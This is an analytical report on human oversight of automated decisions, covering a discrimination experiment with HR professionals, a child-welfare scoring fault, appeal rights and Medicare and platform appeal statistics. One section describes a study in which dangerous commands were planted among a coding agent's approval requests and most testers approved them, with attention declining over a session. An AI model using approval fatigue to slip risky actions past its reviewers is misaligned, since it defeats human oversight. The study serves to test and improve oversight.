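A mammogram has a correct reading, even if it takes two years to learn it. Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to correct, because a single choice of a man over a woman may be perfectly justified. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent it anyway. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), ran the experiment in three stages in Italy and Germany during 2023:

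1. 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up as many sums as they could in five minutes, and then decided how much of an invested loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, with a weaker preference for Germans. The "fair" models did not use either characteristic.
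3. 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, they were no less likely to follow their model than the professionals with the fair model were to follow theirs. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants.

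Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A high rate of overrides is not evidence of effective oversight. The professionals rejected many recommendations but did not single out the discriminatory ones, so even a weak influence from the generic model shifted the overall result against women.

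Overseers who had said beforehand that they preferred men, or Germans, chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with either model as with none. A fair model shifted overseers' average choices but did not reduce the influence of their individual preferences.

The set-up explains part of the failure. The professionals saw only the few facts about each applicant that the generic model used, and had no CV or conversation that might have shown a grade to be wrong. They were also paid for picking good performers, not for being fair, which makes the experiment a less pure test of oversight but perhaps closer to a real job. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

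The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and said that without feedback they could not judge whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. In response, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends guidelines on overriding and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test either remedy. Both seem reasonable, but giving decision-makers data addresses the main difficulty more directly, because someone choosing between two applicants cannot see a pattern that only appears across hundreds of choices.

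### Call screeners who departed from wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a technical fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the agency should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that the fault had been feeding the software wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong.

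*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Its data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the software arrived. The results are now historical because the tool was a fairly simple statistical model and staff had only recently begun to use it.

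The staff did pay attention to the scores. When a child's score for risk of removal from the home was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Before the software was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of those that did.

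But the overseers did not follow the scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only around 30% of the rest. Even when the fault had lowered the removal score by more than 12 points, they were as likely to investigate a report that should have had the mandatory label as one that did have it.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that were wrongly given the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that staff noticed overstated risk. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain some of this, as may the fear of closing a report about a child who is in danger. A correct score might have spared some families an investigation.

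A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the software should have displayed. The correct score could still be a bad prediction, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at the outcomes of investigations. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the staff had noticed real risk. The comparison doesn't show what happened to the children in reports that staff closed without an investigation.

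The staff's success contrasts with the radiologists' difficulty in finding cancers that the software had missed. Both had access to the original material, but in Allegheny County the software had read zeros where the agency's database contained the right figures, which staff could look up. Staff had also heard or read the caller's account, which the software never used. A radiologist looking for a missed tumour has only the image that the software has already read.

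De-Arteaga and colleagues name several other things that may have helped. The staff had learned to judge reports before the software existed, they had time to inspect the records, and they were free to disagree. The score also came without an explanation. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have discouraged staff from opening the records. The researchers were studying past decisions, so they could not vary these conditions to see which mattered. They asked whether employees hired after the software arrived would do as well, a question that becomes more important as fewer staff remember working without a score.

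### Approving every step or stepping in

Users of coding agents provide evidence on the narrower question of whether people pay more attention when they must approve every action or when they intervene as needed. Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software for its users, and by default it used to ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

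Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate is not in itself a failure. To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

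The company was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the method resembles planting threats in X-ray screening, and a benefits official clicking through a long queue would probably show a similar decline over a session.

Experienced users seem less likely to approve each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this increase as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but a user who has switched off approvals has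 few other ways to intervene, and the figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

These users chose the task, can see the result and suffer much of the harm from a mistake. An official reviewing a system's decisions about other people suffers hardly any of the harm from approving a wrongful refusal, so the official's attention might well decline faster.

### What the successes had in common

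None of these studies varied time, information, authority and feedback one at a time, so comparisons between them can only suggest what matters.

The clearest difference is whether reviewers had independent information, meaning information that did not come from the software's output. The call screeners had it and corrected many of the errors, while the professionals choosing between applicants had almost none and corrected few. In the mammography experiments, however, radiologists had the whole scan in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. The order in which they saw the scan and the suggestions may have mattered. Readers in MASAI had instructions to examine the scan first and turn on the software's marks only at the end. A benefits agency could copy this by having employees record a provisional decision before they see the software's answer. This would not help much if the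 employee and the software were both relying on the same wrong record.

Nearly everyone in these studies had the authority to change the outcome, so authority does not explain why some intervened well and others did not. The radiologists could choose any rating, and the professionals could choose any applicant. Reviewers clearly need this authority, as the Polish employment offices showed, but having it did not make people use it well. A modest obstacle does not necessarily stop reviewers from intervening, either. In Allegheny County, staff closed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, although each closure required a supervisor's approval.

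The evidence on time is mostly indirect. Anthropic's testers did worse as the requests piled up, and its users rejected plans much more often than single commands. This contrast fits the idea that people think more carefully about a few substantial questions than about many trivial ones, although plans are also a matter of taste, which gives people more reasons to reject them. MASAI offers similar evidence on selecting cases for closer review. The programme concentrated its second readings on 7% of the scans, and the radiologists did not have to give every scan the same effort.

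Feedback may also explain part of MASAI's success. AI support increased cancer detection by about 20% in the first 80,000 or so participants and by 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, because they found out what happened to the women they recalled. The improvement could also be due to chance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interim increase was not statistically significant.

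In MASAI, radiologists learned fairly soon whether a woman they had recalled had cancer, but might wait two years to learn that they had missed one. Caseworkers can get even less feedback. An employee who confirms a wrongful refusal has no equivalent of a biopsy or cancer registry to check it against, and may never learn of the mistake unless the applicant disputes the decision.

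## How a review starts at the affected person's request

A review on request starts only if the affected person finds out about the decision, notices that it may be wrong and asks the organisation to look again, often within a few weeks. When an overseer selects a case for review, the affected person does not have to do anything.

### The steps from the decision to an answer

The person first has to learn that there was a decision and that software made it. A refusal letter can contain both facts, but some decisions come without any message. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, point out that targeted advertising may count as an automated decision, and that it is then unclear when the decision happens. A jobseeker who never saw the advertisement for a vacancy doesn't know there is a decision to ask about. Lawfare's *Challenging the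 Machine*, which presents recommendations from a workshop on government AI, says people need notice of a decision before they can contest it, and must be able to understand the notice and act on it.

Next, the person has to suspect an error. This is easier after a refusal than after an award that is €30 a month too low, because the award looks like good news.

The person also has to find out how to ask. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West, who studied how platforms remove content. Of these users, 245 had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they did not expect a reply. The 230 who did appeal had problems too, including missing instructions, no answer and no human to talk to.

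After that, the person has to gather evidence, such as payslips, and file the request in time. A human then has to review the case, because rerunning the same software on the same data will normally give the same result. Veale and colleagues add that a review without meaningful human input is as open to challenge as the original decision. Finally, the person needs an answer with reasons so that, if they lose, they can decide whether to go to a tribunal or court.

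People drop out at each of these steps, and the losses compound. Suppose an agency has wrongly refused 1,000 people. The middle column shows the share of people reaching each step who get past it. The figures are invented.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the decision and that software made it | 90% | 900 |
| Suspect an error | 60% | 540 |
| Find out how to ask | 80% | 432 |
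| Gather evidence | 70% | 302 |
| File in time | 90% | 272 |
| Get a human reviewer | 90% | 245 |
| Get a reasoned answer that corrects the error | 70% | 171 |

At least 60% of the people who reach each step get past it, but the process corrects only about 17% of the errors. Even if 90% got past each step, it would correct fewer than half.

The weakest step offers the most room for improvement. If clearer letters led 90% of people to suspect the error instead of 60%, the agency would correct about 257 refusals. Getting everyone to file in time would raise the total only to about 190. The real gain from clearer letters would probably be smaller, because the people who needed them to notice the error might find the later steps harder than those who would have noticed it anyway.

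*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a similar sequence of things a person may lack: an explanation, evidence, a forum, standards for the forum to apply, or a remedy. Each stage requires the one before, so a good appeals body is of little use to someone who can't get the evidence. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those with an outcome, the challenge succeeded in 101 of the 109 where people had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

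Access may explain much less of that gap than it appears to. Stewart warns that the cases that reach a court or regulator are a selected group. The coding may also have widened the gap. Stewart did all of it and, in borderline cases, recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with a strong case are more likely to be able to do that, whatever access they had.

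### When asking is worth the trouble

Someone who could complete every step may still decide not to. A simple rule is that a person asks for a review when

q × B > k,

where q is the chance of success the person believes they have, B is the value at stake and k is the cost of asking, including time, travel and worry.

Suppose k is €40 and the person puts the chance of success at 30%. The person would ask for review of a €600 benefit, because q × B is €180, but not of a €50 benefit, because q × B is only €15. With these numbers, nobody would dispute a decision worth less than about €133. An agency that wrongly withheld €50 from each of 10,000 people could keep €500,000 without receiving any requests for review.

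People with little time don't ask for a review because their k is high. A parent who would lose a day's pay and need a babysitter might face a cost of €200, and would not ask even about the €600 refusal. People who know little about the rules don't ask because their q is low. Someone who assumes the computer is probably right, and puts the chance of success at 5%, expects to gain only €30 from disputing a €600 refusal, even if the true chance is 90%. Someone with both problems would ask only if more than €4,000 were at stake.

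B is the value to the person, which may differ from the amount on the letter. For someone who cannot pay the rent, €50 may be worth far more than its face value, which partly offsets the greater burden of asking. A shortfall of €50 a month also adds up to €600 over a year, although a person looking at one payment may not consider the yearly total.

### Shavell's model of appeals

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell gave the best-known argument for letting the losing party start a review. He notes that the losing party often knows something about whether the decision was a mistake, and that a higher tribunal choosing its own cases would lack this knowledge. If losing parties decide whether to seek review, the tribunal hears only some of the cases, and this may cost less than making every first decision more careful.

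For this to work, people have to appeal wrong decisions and accept right ones. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the condition, which in the notation used here is

return if the decision was wrong > k > return if it was right.

The return on asking for a review is the chance of winning multiplied by the value at stake. Suppose a review of a €600 refusal succeeds 80% of the time if the refusal was wrong and 10% of the time if it was right. The return is then €480 for people wrongly refused and €60 for people rightly refused. If asking costs €100, only the wrongly refused will ask. If it costs €40, both groups will, but the agency can add a fee of between €20 and €440 so that only the wrongly refused ask.

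For a €50 benefit, the return is €40 for a justified request and €5 for an unfounded one. At a cost of €100 nobody asks, and the agency would have to subsidise requests by between €60 and €95 to attract only the justified ones. No single cost works for both benefits, because it would have to be above €60 to deter unfounded requests about the larger benefit and below €40 to encourage justified requests about the smaller one. An agency that treats all requests alike will therefore either receive unfounded requests about large sums or miss justified ones about small sums.

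The model also depends on reviewers judging each case on its merits. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that rational judges would not do this. If only people with a wrong decision appealed, a judge could reverse every decision without reading the file. Then everyone would appeal, and appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones. Shavell replied that a judge who cited the appeal itself as a reason would be acting improperly. That answer is persuasive for courts, which publish their reasons, but less so for an office where nobody sees how the reviewer reached the result.

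The assumption that people who lose can tell right decisions from wrong ones is a more serious problem for automated decisions. Shavell's article considers people with imperfect information, but an opaque system may give them almost no information. Suppose 10% of the €600 refusals are wrong and no applicant can tell which. Everyone then has a 17% chance of success (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), which is worth €102. Everyone will ask for review if asking costs €100, and nobody will if it costs €105, whether or not their refusal was wrong.

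How well review at the applicant's request works depends on the kind of error. Applicants can recognise a refusal based on someone else's debts or on a job they left in March. They may also know the missing fact that caused an error a confidence threshold cannot find. They have no such advantage when the software had the right facts but gave one too much weight.

Shavell (2006) describes another benefit in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*: decision-makers who expect an appeal avoid decisions that would provoke one. In the basic model, where the parties know the right answer, a decision-maker can depart from it by up to the cost of an appeal, so lowering that cost narrows the margin. If a claimant should get €600 and an appeal costs €40, an award of €560 will go unchallenged.

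Shavell calls appeals "monitoring from below by an informed party" and compares them with random checks, which use staff time even when every decision is correct. When software makes the decisions, the threat of an appeal can make only the people who maintain it more careful, and only if reversals have negative consequences for them. If the agency pays the few who complain and leaves the faulty rule in place, the threat of a review does not change later decisions.

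### What a person needs to know to make a request

Australian administrative law gives some idea of what a useful explanation contains. According to Lyons and colleagues, a person entitled to a review of a government decision can request a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. They contrast this with Houston, where the school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and ended some contracts partly on that basis. The company that designed the system treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that they could not meaningfully challenge the dismissals without more information.

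The data about the person are probably the most useful part for someone without technical training. An applicant who sees "income: €28,000" can compare it with a payslip. Without the figure, the applicant may know the refusal is wrong but not what to correct.

An applicant also needs to know whether the error mattered. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have changed the result, such as "with income €2,000 higher, the loan would have been granted". To produce such a statement, the lender changes only some of the applicant's data and reruns the model until the result changes, ideally looking for the smallest change that does this. This does not require the lender to disclose how the model works or the applicant to understand it.

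If the lender recorded an income of €28,000 and the applicant's payslips add up to €31,000, this counterfactual gives strong grounds for a review, because the correct income is above the €30,000 needed for the loan. If the payslips add up to €28,500, correcting the income alone would probably not change the outcome. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals, since different changes can lead to a loan. This also helps the applicant contest the decision, because a second counterfactual about debts might reveal an error that the one about income doesn't, such as someone else's unpaid bill in the file.

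A counterfactual, like any explanation of a model, can accurately describe how the model reached a decision without showing whether the decision was just. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals describe what a decision depended on and need not reflect reality. Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. The statement "If you had been born in January, you would have got the loan" could accurately explain a decision even though the decision was ridiculous.

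In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) distinguish an explanation, which helps someone understand how a decision was made, from a justification, which shows that the decision was appropriate under some norm. A person told that €2,000 more income would have been enough for the loan still doesn't know whether the lender was right to set the limit there, or to leave a disability pension out of the income. To contest either choice, the person needs to know the rule the decision should have followed.

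Explanations can also be too hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including ones that compared the applicant with similar people who got a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The study had only nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, but people without legal training are unlikely to find such explanations easier.

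Stewart would let affected people test the system themselves by submitting changed data and seeing whether the outcome changes. Wachter and colleagues would let the organisation choose which counterfactuals to disclose, and it has little reason to choose an embarrassing one. A rejected job applicant who could change only the age on the form might discover that a younger person with the same record would have got an interview. That result would describe how the model behaves and also be evidence of a breach of the law. The risk is that people could use the tests to find out which false answers work. For high-risk decisions, Stewart suggests access through licensed representatives, which would reduce that risk but raise the cost of asking.

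### Arguments for a right to contest

In the United States, proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on checks of whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people should also have an individual right to contest decisions about them. Kaminski and Urban base this right on due process, the principle that people should get a fair hearing when an authority takes away something important. State and colleagues quote them as saying that contesting a decision helps to correct errors and change unjust outcomes, and makes decisions more predictable and consistent.

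Kaminski and Urban classify such rights by whether they consist of precise rules or a general standard, and by whether they cover only the procedure or also the substance. For example, a procedural rule might give a person 30 days to object and the agency 30 days to answer, while a procedural standard might require only a fair opportunity to object. A substantive right also specifies when the objection must succeed, for instance whenever the agency cannot document the income it used. Precise rules seem better for people with little time or knowledge, because they let people see what they are entitled to without a lawyer. Under a standard, the parties have to argue over that in each case, though a standard can cover situations nobody foresaw.

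One objection to an individual right to request review is that it puts the work on the wrong party. *Does It Matter Who Objects?*, an article on criminal procedure, argues that the duty to prevent an error should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, usually the party that makes the error or benefits from it. If a faulty data feed has caused 10,000 underpayments, the agency can repair it once, while the claimants would have to file 10,000 requests. This is a good argument against relying on requests alone, but not against the right itself, because some errors depend on facts that only the affected person knows.

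Lazcoz and de Hert are concerned instead that a right to human intervention does not in itself ensure that the intervention is meaningful. They would treat human intervention mainly as part of the organisation's duty to answer for its own decisions. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, likewise argues that the right to contest cannot be reduced to the right to human intervention. An official could read a file carefully and confirm the result without answering the applicant's argument.

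Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, points out that people may lack the information they need to use their right, and that the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. He concludes that developers should treat the ability to challenge a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life, an approach he calls contestability by design. Lyons and colleagues quote his minimum requirement, which is that users and third parties should be able to obtain human intervention effectively.

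In a benefits system, this might mean storing the source of every figure so a reviewer can trace a wrong one, and keeping the model version behind each decision so staff can rerun it with corrected data. Both take little work when developers plan for them and may be impossible to add later. Lawfare goes further and advises agencies not to make decisions about individuals with techniques that are incompatible with contestation. Following that advice might make decisions less accurate, including for people who never ask for a review.

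### Suspension, deadlines, scope and representatives

A request has suspensive effect if the decision does not apply until the review is over. Suspension matters most when a decision takes something away. If an agency stops a benefit of €100 a week and the review takes ten weeks, the claimant goes without €1,000 unless the request suspends the decision, and may fall behind on rent before winning. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required New York City to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments.

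Suspending a refusal does not help a new applicant, who was not receiving payments before the decision. That applicant needs an interim payment or a fast review. Suspension also gives people with weak cases a reason to ask for a review, because their payments continue for ten more weeks. The agency can demand the money back from those who lose, but it won't always recover it, and repayment can leave a poor household in debt. Where the decision protects someone else, as when a regulator withdraws a carer's licence, suspension moves the risk of an error onto that person.

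Deadlines let the organisation treat old cases as settled and help to keep the evidence fresh. In the study by Yurrita and colleagues, 21 people who had rented out their homes read a mock letter accusing them of illegal holiday letting. The letter gave them six weeks to object by phone. Phoning makes it easier to ask for a review, but six weeks may be short if the person first has to request the data and wait for a reply. One solution is to count the deadline from when the person has received both the reasons and the data.

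In a fresh review, the reviewer considers the facts again and can replace the decision, while a limited review covers only certain questions, such as whether the decision-maker followed the law. Lyons and colleagues describe both kinds in Australia, where a merits reviewer decides whether the decision was right and can make a new one, but a court carrying out judicial review can only send an unlawful decision back. A limited review is poorly suited to the errors that affected people are best at finding, such as a wrong income figure. If the software applied the rules correctly to that figure, the reviewer has to be able to change it.

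Fresh reviews cost more, and applicants do not bear the full cost. Shavell (2010, *On the Design of the Appeals Process*) notes that people therefore tend to appeal more often than is best for society, and that about three-quarters of US appeals fail. He proposes letting people choose a cheaper preliminary look first. In his example, an appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. With a 25% chance of success, a full appeal is not worthwhile because its expected value is only $62,500. If the preliminary look can separate cases with a 90% chance from those with a 10% chance, starting with it produces a small net gain of about $3,400. A benefits agency could similarly have an official check a disputed figure over the phone. The cheaper option might also attract people who would otherwise not ask for a review.

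Representatives, such as advice centres and unions, can change both sides of the request formula. They know the procedure, which lowers k, and they have seen similar cases, which gives the person a more realistic q. They can also combine claims. If 100 people have each lost €50 and have a 30% chance of success, each claim has an expected value of €15, so none of them will spend €40 on a request. Together, the claims have an expected value of €1,500, enough to justify €400 of a representative's time. Combining claims works best when the losses have the same cause.

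The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of help from both the municipality and others in the same position. They also wanted to talk to someone who could help them understand the decision. Most had professional backgrounds in fields such as law, engineering and computer science, and the accusation was hypothetical. People with less education facing a real penalty might need more support.

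### What requests cannot find

As Binns pointed out, requests for review are unlikely to reveal decisions that wrongly favour the person affected, and lower fees or longer deadlines would not change this. Shavell contrasts benefit claims with lawsuits, in which either party can appeal a decision that favours the other too much.

Some wrong decisions harm people who have no part in the case. If software wrongly gives a council flat to one family, the next family on the list loses it but cannot see the first family's file. When staff at a child-welfare hotline close a report after seeing a low risk score, the child in danger may not know about the report, and a young child could not ask for a review. The organisation could let others request a review for the person harmed, but it would first have to tell them about the case, which may violate someone's privacy.

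Requests are also a poor way to find bias that appears only across many cases, such as the age differences in DWP's fraud flags. Lyons and colleagues suggest that an audit is better suited to finding it. Stewart describes a case in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software had screened out older applicants. The Commission could show this because it examined results across applicants.

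*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes a group right to contest AI systems, which would let people challenge a pattern of results instead of a single one. A group using this right would still need data about people outside it, because a high refusal rate among older applicants is evidence of bias only if younger applicants are refused less often. Individual applicants don't have those figures, and the organisation may not have collected them.

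## How often people ask for review and what happens when they do

Statistics on review at a person's request usually give a request rate, a reversal rate or both. The request rate is the share of adverse decisions that someone asks to have reviewed, and the reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the review changes. Such figures exist for US health insurance, online platforms in the European Union and unemployment benefits in Michigan. Software's role in these decisions ranged from helping insurance staff to issuing fraud accusations on its own, so the figures are better evidence of how people use a right to review than of how accurate automated decisions are.

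### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. More than half of its members get their cover from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. After a denial, the patient or the doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider.

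Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. The appeal rate was up from 7.5% in 2019, while the reversal rate had been above 80% every year.

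People made or checked many of these denials. Insurers' clinical staff review prior authorisation requests, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general. But KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that AI systems can also help insurers make coverage decisions, often with no human involved. In 2025 many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review denials involving clinical issues. The appeal figures do not separate denials by software from denials by staff.

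Newer figures are available because a rule required insurers to publish their 2025 results. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports reversal rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run plans under Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes), and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that appeals became less successful. The rule also lets insurers leave out the number of appeals, so the new figures don't show how often people asked for review.

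The gap between Medicare Advantage and the other two markets may have more to do with what follows an appeal than with the first decision. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers reconsider more carefully. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may instead give in because being overruled by the independent reviewer would lower their plans' quality ratings. In that case, insurers would be reversing some denials they still thought were right.

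### What a reversal rate can prove

Suppose an agency issues 100 refusals, people appeal 12 of them, and the agency reverses 80% of those 12. On average, that makes 9.6 reversals and 2.4 confirmations. If the reviewers always reach the right answer, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.6, if the 88 unreviewed refusals were all right, to 97.6, if they were all wrong.

In general, with a request rate a and a reversal rate r, the share of decisions that were wrong lies between

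a × r and a × r + (1 − a).

The gap between these limits is 1 − a, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the limits are 9.3% and 97.8%. The gap would narrow only if more people appealed or if someone checked the decisions nobody appealed. Reviewing the existing appeals more thoroughly would not change it.

It is tempting to apply the 80% to all 100 refusals, but that would be justified only if the appealed cases resembled a random sample. They don't, because appeals come mostly from people who think they can win, have a lot at stake or have help. Two invented agencies show how much this matters:

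- The first agency wrongly refuses 20 people in 100. Of those, 48% appeal, while only 3% of the rightly refused do.
- The second agency wrongly refuses 80 people in 100. Its applicants can't tell whether their refusal was wrong, and 12% of both groups appeal.

Both agencies receive 12 appeals and reverse 80% of them, so they publish the same statistics. But the second agency makes four times as many errors and corrects 12% of them, while the first corrects 48%.

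Appeals can also have a high reversal rate but prove few errors. In 2022, people in traditional Medicare, which the government provides directly, won 63.9% of their appeals over medical equipment and 26.3% of those over ambulance transport. However, they appealed 1.5% of the equipment denials and 19.6% of the ambulance denials. Appeals therefore reversed about 1% of all equipment denials and about 5% of all ambulance denials.

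The HHS inspector general's figures on care after a hospital stay show a similar pattern. They come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and a companion report, which KFF summarises. The last two columns are calculated with the formula above.

| Type of facility | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
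|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Appeals succeed more than twice as often for nursing facilities as for long-term care hospitals, but the lowest possible shares of wrong denials are only four percentage points apart. The inspector general concludes from the 95% success rate for nursing facilities that insurers denied some patients care they needed, and is concerned about the denials nobody appealed. Both the conclusion and the concern are reasonable, but the 95% covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't mean that 95% of all nursing-facility denials were wrong.

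### When a reversal is not an error

Even the lower limit depends on each reversal having corrected a mistake. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) consider this for platforms that remove users' posts. They count a successful appeal as proof of an error only if the second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same standard as the first, which excludes reversals based on new evidence, a changed policy or goodwill. If a share ε of the R reversals fails this test, the number of proven errors falls to (1 − ε) × R. In the example with 12 appeals, the lower limit would drop from 9.6 to 7.2 if a quarter of the reversals were based on new evidence.

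Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, mainly argue that appeals can establish a minimum number of errors, no matter who appeals. Appeals are a poor basis for estimating the total number of errors, but the errors they prove still happened. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals. It has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of those reversals were made for some reason other than correcting an error. Agarwal and colleagues present this as theory and didn't test it on a platform's records.

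The upper limit depends on the opposite assumption, that every confirmed decision was right. If reviewers also confirm some wrong decisions, the true share of errors could be as high as 100%.

New evidence is probably a common reason for reversals in health insurance. KFF notes that a high reversal rate could mean that the original requests lacked required documents. But the inspector general's 2022 report found that insurers sometimes denied requests for lack of documentation when the patient's file already contained enough.

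For the same report, coding experts, and physicians in some cases, reviewed a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. The report estimates that 13% of the requests these insurers denied met Medicare's coverage rules. By comparison, in 2019 insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

Appeals overturned about 6% of all denials in 2019, since 7.5% of denials were appealed and a little over 80% of those were reversed. If all the overturned denials had met the coverage rules, appeals corrected about half of the wrong denials. The share was lower if some reversals rested on new documents. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and covered one week. It may also be out of date, since HHS OIG lists all three of its recommendations from the study as implemented by July 2025.

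### Complaints about online platforms

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets users complain to an online platform free of charge if it removes their post or suspends their account. They have at least six months to do so from the day the platform informs them of the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it solely by automated means. This rule doesn't apply to the original decision, so software can remove a post on its own, but a human must be involved if the user complains.

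TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*). The share was 94.1% in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

The degree of automation elsewhere is less certain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier studies in which X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but did not label the actions as fully automated in the EU's database of individual decisions. The uniform processing times at TikTok and X lead HateAid, a German campaign group, to suspect that these platforms also fail to label automated decisions (*Rights without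 reach*, 2025).

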